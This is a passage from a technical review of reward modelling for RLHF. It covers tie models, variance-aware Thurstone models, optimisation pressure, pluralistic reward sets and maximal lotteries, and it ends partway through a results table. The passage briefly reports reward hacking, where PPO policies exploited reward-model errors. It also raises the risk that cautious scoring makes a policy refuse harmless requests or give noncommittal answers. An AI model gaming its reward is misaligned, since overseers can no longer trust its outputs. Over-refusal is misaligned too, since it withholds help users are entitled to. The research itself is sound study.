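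The published maps and clusters use z itself, which the votes do determine. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leaders in September 2024, form their own tier, and the other clusters closely follow the ranking. This pattern is partly to be expected, because z contains the difference in mean scores, so chatbots far apart in the ranking will be far apart on the map.

The table shows the typical error in the predicted numbers of wins, losses and, if the model includes them, ties. "Separate variances" means k is zero, as in Case III.

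| Model and data | No covariance | Separate variances | Three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, ties as half wins, fitted data | 29.7 | 26.2 | 17.4 |
| The same, held-out data | 27.4 | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| Rao-Kupper, ten tie factors, fitted data | 30.9 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| The same, held-out data | 32.7 | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| Davidson, ten tie factors, fitted data | 34.7 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| The same, held-out data | 34.2 | 32.3 | 31.6 |

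Three factors cut the error on the fitted data by about a third or more. Most of that gain disappears on held-out data, and the small improvements that remain were measured on a single random split. For the Bradley-Terry model, adding three factors slightly increased the divergence between predicted and observed probabilities on held-out data, from 0.0146 to 0.0155. The factors probably fit mostly noise in the vote counts.

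## How hard does each model push a policy on contested outputs?

Different reward models can learn different reward gaps from the same votes, and training a policy magnifies those differences. If two responses differ in reward by d, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds between them by exp(d/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. This factor is the optimisation pressure on the pair. A pressure of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a pressure of 100 turns even odds into 100 to 1. The formula assumes a KL penalty, which most RLHF implementations still use in 2026, according to Lambert.

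### The same votes, different pressures

In the earlier example, 35 per cent of verdicts went to A, 7 per cent went to B and 58 per cent were ties. Settling the ties by coin flip gave a gap of 0.58, which at β = 0.1 means a pressure towards A of about 340. At the same β, the Rao-Kupper model's gap of 1 means a pressure of about 22,000, and the gap of 1.64 from dropping the ties means about 13 million.

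Davidson's model fits these votes as well as the Rao-Kupper model does, but its gap is 1.64 instead of 1, so it pushes the policy almost 600 times harder.

These figures exaggerate the practical difference, because developers usually try several values of β and keep the one that gives the best outputs. Lambert notes that in DPO the best β depends on the model and the data. Tuning β cancels any factor common to all the gaps, so only their relative sizes matter.

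Suppose the dataset also contains a clear pair with a true gap of 4. On this pair, Rao-Kupper judges would choose the better response 92 per cent of the time and declare a tie 8 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows the pressure on the close pair when the developer sets β so that the pressure on the clear pair is 1,000.

| Model | Gap, close pair | Gap, clear pair | Pressure on close pair, β = 0.1 | Pressure on close pair, β tuned |
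|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, ties settled by coin | 0.58 | 3.08 | 340 | 3.7 |
| Davidson, ν = 1.86 | 1.64 | 7.35 | 13 million | 4.7 |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 5 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 22,000 | 5.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, ties dropped | 1.64 | 5.53 | 13 million | 7.7 |

After tuning, the highest pressure on the close pair is only about twice the lowest. Settling ties by coin flip puts the least pressure on close pairs because it shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. Dropping ties puts the most pressure on them because it inflates small gaps the most. Davidson's model pushes less hard than Rao and Kupper's.

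### A single verdict on a divided pair

If the only verdict on a pair is a tie, both tie models set the reward gap to zero, because that is where a tie is most likely. The pressure is then 1 for every β, so the policy keeps its starting odds between the two outputs.

If every verdict on a pair favors A, even if there is only one, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimal policy then never writes B, however large the KL penalty's weight β is.

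Small samples often look more one-sided than opinion really is. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, three judges will all agree about half the time. If people are evenly divided, three judges will split 2 to 1 three times in four, which gives a gap of 0.69 and a pressure of about 1,000 at β = 0.1, in a direction decided by chance. The rest of the time they will all agree, and the pressure has no limit.

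A tie button does little to prevent this on contested outputs, because judges with strong preferences rarely press it. In the example of the two answers about a failing marriage, each judge perceives a gap of 4 in favour of either the blunt answer or the gentle one. With ν = 5, a Rao-Kupper judge would declare a tie only 8 per cent of the time, so a dataset with one verdict per pair would nearly always record a clear win for one side.

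In practice, reward models underfit their training data and don't learn infinite gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this underfitting is crucial to keeping the policy near its starting model in standard RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. In the 2024 translation experiments, DPO trained without ties at β = 0.1 often gave near-equal translations a gap of around 13, which is a pressure of exp(130), or about 10^56.

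Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which rewards a response for its share of the votes instead of the log-odds. A vote share can't exceed 1, whereas log-odds have no upper limit and make a rise from 99 to 99.6 per cent worth about as much as a rise from 50 to 73. For two responses that appear equally often in the data, IPO's pressure is exp((q − ½)/β), where q is A's share of the votes.

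| Vote for A | Bradley-Terry pressure, β = 0.1 | IPO pressure, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 100% | unlimited | 148 |

IPO still pushes the policy by a factor of 148 after a single vote on an evenly divided pair, but a larger β can reduce that factor. Conservative DPO, which Lambert also describes, assumes that a fixed percentage of the labels are wrong. At 10 per cent, it treats a single vote as a 90 per cent majority. This makes the gap finite, but at β = 0.1 it still pushes the policy by a factor of 3.5 billion.

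### The unit of the reward

In Case III, votes don't determine the unit of the means and dispersions, but the policy depends on that unit. Multiplying all the means and dispersions by a number c changes the pressure on a pair to exp(cd/β), which has the same effect as dividing β by c.

In the earlier example, poem A has a mean of 1 and a dispersion of 0.5, and poem C has a mean of 1.5 and a dispersion of 3. C beats A in 57 per cent of votes. The difference in their means is 0.5, so the pressure towards C at β = 0.1 is 148. If the fitting procedure returns means and dispersions twice as large, which fit the data equally well, the pressure is 22,000.

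If c is the same for every prompt, tuning β corrects for it. But the votes don't determine c, so it can also vary from prompt to prompt. A network might learn a scale of 1 for recipes and 3 for poems. A 57 per cent vote that produced a pressure of 148 on a recipe would then produce one of 3.3 million on a poem, and no single β could correct both. Sharing one network across prompts probably limits how much the scales differ, but it doesn't ensure that they are right. The two threshold questions proposed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* would ensure this if judges apply the same standards to every prompt.

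Some training algorithms divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. This removes any prompt-specific scale, but it also removes differences that the developer may want to keep. If the rewards for one prompt are 0.4 apart because judges split 60 to 40, and those for another are 2.2 apart because judges split 90 to 10, the division makes the two gaps equal. Training then pushes the policy as hard on the contested prompt as on the clear one.

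### Three rules for the same three poems

A developer who has fitted Case III must still decide which number to use as the policy's reward. The table compares three choices for the poems: the Bradley-Terry scores, which ignore dispersion; the Case III means; and the tenth percentile of each poem's latent utility, which is the mean minus 1.28 dispersions. The right-hand columns show what the ideal policy would write if it started with equal odds and β were 0.5.

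| Reward | A | B | C | Writes A (%) | Writes B (%) | Writes C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | 1.50 | 0 | 1.34 | 56.3 | 2.8 | 40.9 |
| Case III mean | 1.00 | 0 | 1.50 | 25.9 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Tenth percentile | 0.36 | −0.64 | −2.34 | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.4 |

The second and third rows come from the same fitted model, but C is the policy's usual answer under one rule and almost disappears under the other. Modelling variance therefore does not in itself make a policy cautious. A developer who used the ninetieth percentile would get a policy that wrote almost only C.

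Replacing Bradley-Terry with Case III can push a policy harder towards contested outputs. Bradley-Terry can fit split votes only by shrinking the gap between the two rewards, which also weakens the push. Case III attributes the split to dispersion and leaves the difference in means intact. If the policy is then trained only on the means, the disagreement no longer affects it, and it is pushed harder towards the contested poem.

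Even a mildly cautious rule changes the ranking. A overtakes C at any percentile below the 42nd, and B overtakes C below the 27th. The strength of the push is less certain than the ranking, because the votes on these poems would be the same if A had a mean of 1.58 and a dispersion of 1, and C a mean of 2.39 and a dispersion of 4.82. The tenth-percentile rule would still rank them A, B, C, but at β = 0.5 it would push against C relative to A by a factor of about 3,500 instead of 220.

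### Should disagreement count against a response?

One reason to penalise variance is that bad experiences may matter more than good ones. About 31 per cent of judges' impressions of C fall below 0, the average value of B, compared with 2 per cent for A. This hardly matters for a poem, but medication advice that serves most people well and misleads a third of them is a poor choice, even if it has the highest average value.

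Another reason is that a policy optimized for high scores will favor responses whose scores are high by mistake. Suppose sixteen responses are equally good, but their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest score will be about 3.5 too high on average. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it will be about 0.35 too high. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each score makes responses with unreliable scores less likely to rank first. In experiments reported in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, ranking responses by a lower percentile of their score distributions selected better ones.

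This second argument concerns errors in the score, which are different from disagreement among judges. If 10,000 people vote on a divisive joke, the developer will know its average value very accurately, but the judges will still be divided, so a penalty on dispersion would count against the joke. The argument therefore supports the penalty only where judges disagree because a response is hard to assess, or where a network's estimate of dispersion partly measures uncertainty in its own score.

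The main objection to the cautious rule is that variance rises when a response is unusually good for a few people as well as when it is unusually bad for them. Suppose the chatbot that advises students on college applications could include a paragraph about grants, worth −0.2 to the 90 per cent of users who don't need it and 5 to the 10 per cent who do. The paragraph's average value is 0.32 and its standard deviation is 1.56, so the formula for the tenth percentile gives −1.68. Leaving it out is worth 0 to everybody. The cautious rule therefore omits the paragraph, although nobody would lose more than 0.2 by reading it and some would gain 5.

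Reversing the signs, so that the paragraph is worth 0.2 to most users and −5 to the rest, leaves the standard deviation and the penalty unchanged. A developer needs the shape of the distribution to tell these cases apart, and a mean and a dispersion don't provide it.

A variance penalty also favours answers that commit to nothing, because a policy can lower the variance of almost any answer by removing its content. Advising a couple to "communicate openly", for example, will divide opinion less than telling them to separate. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often the safer choice on highly contested questions. But they warn that relying on such answers too much makes a system less useful, and that apparently neutral wording can be biased.

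A penalty therefore seems easiest to defend where a bad answer does serious harm and a dull one does little. It seems much harder to defend in creative writing, where dullness is a serious fault and a bad answer rarely does much harm.

### Several reward functions

Halpern and colleagues train several reward functions, each with a weight, so they don't have to choose between the mean and a percentile. They call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. Each function is then used to train its own policy.

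For the two answers about marriage, two reward functions would be enough, one preferring the blunt answer and one the gentle answer, each with a weight of one half. Suppose the starting model writes the gentle answer 90 per cent of the time. A single reward model trained on the pooled votes would leave that share unchanged. With two functions, the policy trained on each would almost always write the answer its function prefers, provided the function scores the two answers far enough apart. Picking one of the two policies at random for each request would then produce each answer about half the time, matching the public's split regardless of the starting model.

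Halpern and colleagues discuss three ways to use the policies. The system can pick one at random, match one to a user's stated preference, or query all of them and either show the different answers side by side or merge them into one. For somebody with a failing marriage, seeing both answers is probably more useful than getting one at random.

The method doesn't need many functions. If we drew k annotators at random and could copy their preferences exactly, the average squared error in the vote shares would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, that bound is 0.01, which means a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

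Their practical method trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains each later one on the remaining errors, and readjusts the weights after each addition. They tested it on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, whose preferences come from reward models instead of people. On every dataset, two to four reward functions matched the votes on new prompts better than any single function could, and the gains tapered off at about six.

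That comparison treats a single function as if it predicted a unanimous vote for the response it prefers, so its squared error on a 60-40 pair is at least 0.16. A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can predict 60 per cent and have no error. The comparison therefore doesn't show that several functions predict votes better than one Bradley-Terry model. Their advantage is that they produce different policies.

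Pairwise calibration also doesn't determine how strongly each reward function pushes a policy. It depends only on which response each function prefers, not on the size of the preference. Multiplying one function's rewards by ten would therefore leave the set of functions calibrated but make the policy trained on it far more extreme.

The method also cannot represent indifference, because Halpern and colleagues assume that no reward function gives two responses the same score. If every annotator finds two phrasings equally good and the data record a 50 per cent vote, half the functions by weight must prefer one phrasing and half the other, just as they would if the annotators were evenly split. Each policy may then avoid a good phrasing for no reason.

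The functions also don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half the judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but the favourite of half the judges in the second. The pairwise votes are the same in both, so a calibrated set might lead the system to write B half the time or never.

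Some functions in a calibrated set may also represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove the functions that least match the annotators' choices while keeping the set approximately calibrated. That would exclude a reward function that scores abusive answers highly, but it could also exclude one that represents a small minority with unusual but reasonable preferences.

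### Maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes using maximal lotteries, a rule from voting theory that needs no reward scores. A lottery is a set of probabilities with which the policy writes each response. It is maximal if a random judge would prefer a response drawn from it at least half the time over a response drawn from any other lottery. Nash learning from human feedback aims at the same solution by training a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

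If one response beats every other by a majority, a maximal lottery always chooses it. If the majorities form a cycle, it randomises among the responses. To test this, Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated five people choosing a favourite colour. Two ranked them red, green, blue, and three ranked them blue, red, green. Blue beats both other colours, but red has the highest Borda count. A small language model trained by standard RLHF answered "red" almost every time, while one trained towards a maximal lottery answered "blue". When green was removed, the RLHF model switched to "blue" and the lottery model still answered "blue". When the preferences formed a perfect cycle, the lottery model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled arbitrarily on one.

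A maximal lottery counts an indifferent judge as half a vote for each side. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that forcing indifferent judges to choose gives the same lottery if they choose at random. With two responses, dropping the ties also makes no difference, because only the direction of the majority matters. In the 35/58/7 example, a maximal lottery chooses A every time under all three treatments. The same treatments gave Bradley-Terry and Rao-Kupper gaps between 0.58 and 1.64.

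The rule is very decisive on contested outputs because it ignores the size of the majority. Of the three poems, it always chooses C, which beats A with 57 per cent of the votes and B with 69. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if slightly more than half the population prefers A to B, both a maximal lottery and RLHF without a KL penalty always write A. A tiny shift in opinion would make them always write B instead. RLHF with a KL penalty responds more gradually. If the starting policy is equally likely to write A or B, and 51 per cent of voters prefer A, the trained policy writes A 60 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and 98 per cent at β = 0.01.

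Kim and colleagues would rather have a policy write each response roughly as often as people rank it first. Votes on pairs limit those shares but don't determine them. Anyone who ranks a response first votes for it in every comparison, so if each judge has a fixed ranking of the three poems, at most 43 per cent can rank A first, 8 per cent B and 57 per cent C. At least 36 per cent must therefore rank A first, and at least 49 per cent C. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are compatible with the votes and build a policy close to them. For these poems, it would write both A and C often.

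### Average utility and the people below it

A maximal lottery ignores how strongly people feel, but it still guarantees a reasonable average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and that a user who assigns u to A and v to B prefers A with probability σ(t(u − v)). The larger t is, the more reliably users prefer the response with the higher utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

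When t is 4, a user who prefers one output as strongly as possible votes for it 98 per cent of the time. The distortion of a maximal lottery is then at most 2.07, so users get at least 48 per cent of the best possible average utility. The argument for this bound starts with one user's expected margin of A over B, which is the probability that the user votes for A minus the probability that they vote for B.

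1. The margin rises with the difference u − v, steeply at first and then more slowly. For positive differences it lies between 0.96 · (u − v) and 2 · (u − v).
2. For any two values, the margin is therefore at most 2u − 0.96v.
3. Draw A from the maximal lottery and B from the lottery with the highest average utility. Since no lottery beats the maximal one, the average margin is at least zero.
4. Averaging step 2 over all users then shows that twice the maximal lottery's average utility is at least 0.96 times the best average, which gives the 48 per cent.

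Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better ratio for every possible population if each user makes only one comparison. The guarantee for Nash learning also holds when the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of its starting model. Under the same limit, RLHF's worst-case ratio is much worse and grows exponentially with t, though RLHF may do much better on a typical population.

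A policy with a good average utility can also serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Every policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of one half, while a policy that can use each user's type can reach an average of 1 by giving everyone the response they want.

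Their algorithm learns a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. It gives every group at once the guarantee that a maximal lottery gives the whole population, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, training used one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The developer has to choose the groups before training and must know which ones a user belongs to when the policy answers. The guarantee is much stronger when a group's members want the same thing. If they are divided over a response, they face the same problem as the whole population did.

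## What have experiments with learned variances found?

A developer who doesn't know which group each judge belongs to can still train a reward model to estimate how widely opinions of a response vary. Such models have usually done about as well as Bradley-Terry when trained on votes alone. Gains were clearer when developers scored responses cautiously or added information not in the votes.

### Two instructions in one dataset

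In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model that output a distribution of scores for each response, an approach they call distributional preference learning. The mean-and-variance version is Thurstone's Case III, with the means and dispersions predicted by a neural network. The categorical version spreads probability over evenly spaced scores, so it can also represent a split between people who score a response high and people who score it low, with nobody in between. Its predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's, with equal scores counting as half a win. This prediction depends on the order of the scores but not on the distances between them, so the even spacing is a convention. Changing the spacing can change which response has the higher mean, but not which has the higher median or first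 percentile.

The first experiment used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Every judge values an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the judges value an option at twice its number and the other half at zero. Option 0.9 therefore has an average value of 0.9 but wins only half its comparisons, while option 0.7 wins 80 per cent, so Bradley-Terry ranks 0.7 higher. The distributional models correctly gave high variances to the options that judges disagreed on.

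They did this even though they wrongly assume that the draws for the two options are independent. A judge stays in the same camp for both options in a comparison, so option 0.95 beats option 0.85 in 75 per cent of comparisons. A model with the correct distribution for each option but independent draws would predict 62.5 per cent.

The main experiment used the HH-RLHF dataset. For half of the dataset's comparisons, judges had to pick the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the instruction that applied to each comparison. A helpful answer to a dangerous question therefore gets conflicting labels, even if all the judges agree that it is both helpful and harmful.

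Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They paired a safe answer to each prompt with a jailbroken one and counted how often each reward model scored the jailbroken answer higher. On ordinary prompts, they checked how often each model gave the higher score to the response the judges had found more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers jailbroken answer (%) | Agrees on helpfulness (%) |
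|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by first percentile | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, scored by first percentile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Using only the mean of the learned distribution as the score, both distributional models gave jailbroken answers the higher score more often than the standard model did. The improvement came entirely from the cautious score, which for the mean-and-variance version is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. The categorical version improved more with cautious scoring, perhaps because it can assign a small probability to a very low score, whereas a normal distribution has to widen in both directions.

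Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that caution did not harm accuracy on ordinary prompts. This holds when the cautious categorical model is compared with the same model scored by its mean, but both cautious models agreed with the judges about two percentage points less often than the standard model. That seems a small loss in exchange for nearly halving the jailbreak rate. However, they tested the models only on choices between ready-made answers. A policy trained to maximise the first percentile might find other harmful answers, or refuse too many harmless requests.

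They also calculated the share of the total variance in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from disagreement about the same response. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The share was lowest for the combined data in both versions, so both detected its mix of two standards without being given labels for them. But the two versions gave different shares for the same data, so the share is more useful for comparing datasets under one model than for measuring disagreement.

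### Keeping track of who disagrees

A separate distribution for each response doesn't show whether the people who dislike one response also dislike another. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that this matters when a system acts in several steps. Suppose half the public values step A at 1 and the other half at 0, and opinion on step B splits in the same way. The distributions for the individual steps are the same whether or not the same people like both. If they do, taking both steps gives those people 2 and everybody else 0. If each person likes only one step, everybody gets 1.

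Their method therefore learns a set of complete reward functions, each of which should suit some group of judges. It starts with random candidates and puts the judges' votes in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first vote, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any vote with which no remaining candidate agrees. The survivor goes into the next generation. After many rounds, each with a new random order, the algorithm makes small random changes to the survivors and repeats the process with them. When two votes conflict, the earlier one takes priority, so different orders favour different groups.

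On the same jailbreak test, the average score over the set was higher for the jailbroken answer 17.6 per cent of the time and agreed with the judges on helpfulness 66.1 per cent of the time. Using the tenth percentile of the set lowered these figures to 15.0 and 65.7 per cent. Unlike the distributional models, this method did better than the standard model on jailbreaks even without a cautious score. It changed only the last layer of an existing reward model and took less than an hour on one GPU.

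Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tested an older method that collects many reward functions that fit the votes well under the Bradley-Terry model. Using the tenth percentile of their scores lowered the jailbreak rate only from 28.3 to 27.8 per cent, but cut agreement on helpfulness from 67.5 to 50.4 per cent, which is about chance. A cautious score apparently helps only if the reward functions differ on the relevant qualities.

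Their figures for the standard and distributional models match the 2023 results to the decimal, so they probably copied those results instead of rerunning the models. The small difference between their 15.0 per cent and the categorical model's 13.4 per cent is therefore hard to interpret.

### Gaussian reward models and anchors

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports a broader test of learned variances. The researchers trained reward models on about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, 9,000 from HelpSteer2, 20,000 from HelpSteer3 and 40,000 from PersonalLLM, where ten reward models cast the votes. They dropped every pair with an exactly even vote, which removed pairs that all the judges called a tie as well as pairs on which the judges were evenly divided.

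The study compared a Gaussian model (another name for the mean-and-variance model) with two Bradley-Terry models, one trained on vote shares and the other on the majority's choice. It also trained Gaussian models with anchors, the two threshold labels that fix the unit of the scores. One set of anchors came from the Skywork reward model. For two others, the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated each response on six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores.

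The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, for networks based on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

| Data and network | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | V4-Pro anchors | V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
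| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |

Averaged over the six rows, the plain Gaussian model scored 69.9 per cent and Bradley-Terry with vote shares scored 69.5 per cent. On PPE-P, a second benchmark based on human preferences, both averaged 58.4 per cent. The paper mentions a 2025 master's thesis by Evan Frick in which a Gaussian reward model also performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

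Anchors beat the plain Gaussian model in 15 of the 18 comparisons in the table, by 4.5 points on average. The exceptions were V4-Flash anchors on PersonalLLM, and Skywork and V4-Flash anchors on HelpSteer2 with the larger network. The biggest gains were in the first row, where Bradley-Terry with vote shares did worse than guessing, so unstable training may explain some of those gains. On PPE-P, anchors added only half a point on average.

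The researchers also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, for which lower is better. With the larger network and MultiPref, the RewardBench score was 0.203 for Bradley-Terry with vote shares, 0.178 for the plain Gaussian model and 0.151 with Skywork anchors. On PPE-P, the small Skywork-anchored networks scored between 0.241 and 0.254, about the same as the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50 per cent. Training on the majority's choice gave the worst scores there, as high as 0.31, because it treats a narrow majority as certain.

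It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning the variance. The Skywork model that supplied the anchors scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench, higher than any model in the table. An anchored network might simply be learning to copy a better reward model. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same anchor labels would have tested this, but the baselines don't include one.

The results with DeepSeek anchors are some evidence that the network does more than copy V4-Flash. V4-Flash alone scored 81.7 per cent on RewardBench. With MultiPref and the larger network, the plain Gaussian model scored 78.3 per cent with votes alone and 83.1 per cent with both votes and V4-Flash anchors, only slightly better than V4-Flash. With the 1-billion-parameter network, half of the anchor labels were enough to beat nearly all the baselines on RewardBench.

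Without anchors, the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and anchors weakened the correlation. If a model's standard deviation were always a constant plus half the mean, its tenth percentile would be 0.36 times the mean minus another constant. Ranking responses by tenth percentile would then give the same order as ranking them by mean, so the learned variance would add nothing to the ranking. A strong correlation therefore makes it harder to find a separate use for the variances, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong, since people might really disagree more about better responses.

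### Choosing answers and training a policy

The same researchers then used their reward models, trained on MultiPref, to choose among answers from a small Llama model. The Llama model generated 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, either from the first few or from all 64. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, scored the selected answers, and the researchers treated its scores as the true quality. The anchored models selected the best answers, especially with Skywork anchors, and scoring by lower percentiles of the learned distribution led to better selections than scoring by higher ones. The plain Gaussian model and the two Bradley-Terry models did about equally well.

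Training the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced larger differences. In this test, learning a variance without anchors was worse than not learning one. UltraRM's scores soon fell for policies trained against the plain Gaussian model or against Bradley-Terry with majority labels. They fell more slowly for policies trained against Bradley-Terry with vote shares, and stayed high throughout for those trained against the anchored models.

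The researchers attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which the policy exploited the reward model's mistakes. The scale of the rewards may also have contributed. They list a single KL coefficient, 0.02, for PPO training, so a reward model with larger gaps between rewards would have had more influence on its policy relative to the KL penalty. Majority labels produce larger gaps than vote shares, and votes do not determine the scale of a plain Gaussian model's rewards. Tuning the coefficient separately for each reward model would show whether the plain Gaussian model is worse or only had the wrong scale.

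These experiments suggest that answers with a high learned variance are often worse according to another reward model, which supports using lower percentiles to guard against errors in the score. They cannot show whether lower percentiles also protect people who disagree with the majority, because UltraRM gives each answer only one score. Testing that would require separate scores from people with different tastes.

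### When the noise belongs to the annotator

Some annotators are more reliable than others, perhaps because they know the subject or read more carefully. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give all annotators the same reward function but let their reliability vary:

P(A beats B) = σ(k(x) · d)

Here x is information about the annotator, such as age or education, and k(x) is the reliability the model predicts from it. If the reward gap is 1, an annotator with reliability 2 picks the better response 88 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for an annotator with reliability 0.5.

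Ignoring these differences distorts the learned gaps. If half the votes come from each kind of annotator, Bradley-Terry turns a true gap of 1 into 1.11 and a true gap of 4 into 2.76. The larger gap shrinks because the unreliable annotators still make mistakes on pairs that the others almost always judge correctly.

Doubling every reliability and halving every reward leaves the votes unchanged, so Liu and colleagues fix part of the formula for reliability in advance. Their algorithm then alternates between improving the rewards with the reliabilities held fixed and improving the reliabilities with the rewards held fixed. Each step is a convex problem, but optimizing both together is not.

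They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards. In simulations, the 95 per cent intervals for the model's parameters contained the true values between 94.8 and 95.8 per cent of the time. With 600 comparisons, however, the intervals averaged 1.26 wide, while the true parameters were all between 0.25 and 0.5. A reward model for text has far more parameters than the five in this simulation, so it would need much more data for useful intervals.

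Liu and colleagues choose the answer whose interval has the highest lower end, and report that this can work better than choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward. The method resembles scoring by a low percentile, but the interval measures uncertainty about the reward, not disagreement among judges.

If younger annotators prefer blunt advice and older ones prefer gentle advice, a model with one reward function for all annotators can fit both groups only by giving one of them a negative reliability. Liu and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign that annotators lack expertise or are even adversarial, but in this example the negative value would reflect a difference in taste.

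MixDPO, a 2026 method by Imai and colleagues, needs no information about the annotators. It treats the reliability of the annotator behind each vote as a random draw, and learns the distribution while training the policy. When votes are anonymous, this distribution affects only the curve that converts reward gaps into vote shares. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compared MixDPO with ordinary DPO. MixDPO won 48.1 per cent of contests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 49.4 per cent with a 1-billion-parameter one, and neither result differs clearly from 50 per cent. However, the researchers were testing a rival to their own method and did not retune MixDPO exhaustively.

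### A noise scale for each prompt

That paper's own method assigns the noise to the prompt. It uses the strength of each preference, from 1 to 3, as a margin and gives each prompt a scale s. The researchers tried two ways of combining them with the reward gap d, putting either of these scores into the logistic loss:

score 1 = d/s − margin

score 2 = (d − margin)/s

With a margin of 2 and a prompt whose scale is 2, the first formula requires a gap of 4 before the score becomes positive, so noisier prompts need larger gaps. The second requires a gap of 2 whatever the scale, but a larger scale makes the loss less sensitive to any shortfall. At a gap of 2, doubling the scale from 1 to 2 halves the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap.

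To learn the scale, they split the prompts into five parts and trained five auxiliary policies, each on four of the parts. They used each policy to calculate the reward gaps on the part left out of its training. They then trained a small network to predict the scale from the prompt, limited to between 0.5 and 2, and kept the network fixed while training the final policy.

One variant also divided each response's log-probability ratio by its length. DPO adds up these ratios over all the words, so long responses can have large gaps just because they are long. Uneven lengths can also distort the learned scale.

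The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer3. The middle columns give win rates against DPO on two sets of prompts, with a Skywork reward model as judge. The last column gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4.1 as judge. SimPO is a variant of DPO that also divides by length but doesn't use a reference model.

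| Method | 400 prompts (%) | 800 prompts (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.4 |
| SimPO | 61.0 | 58.9 | 15.3 |
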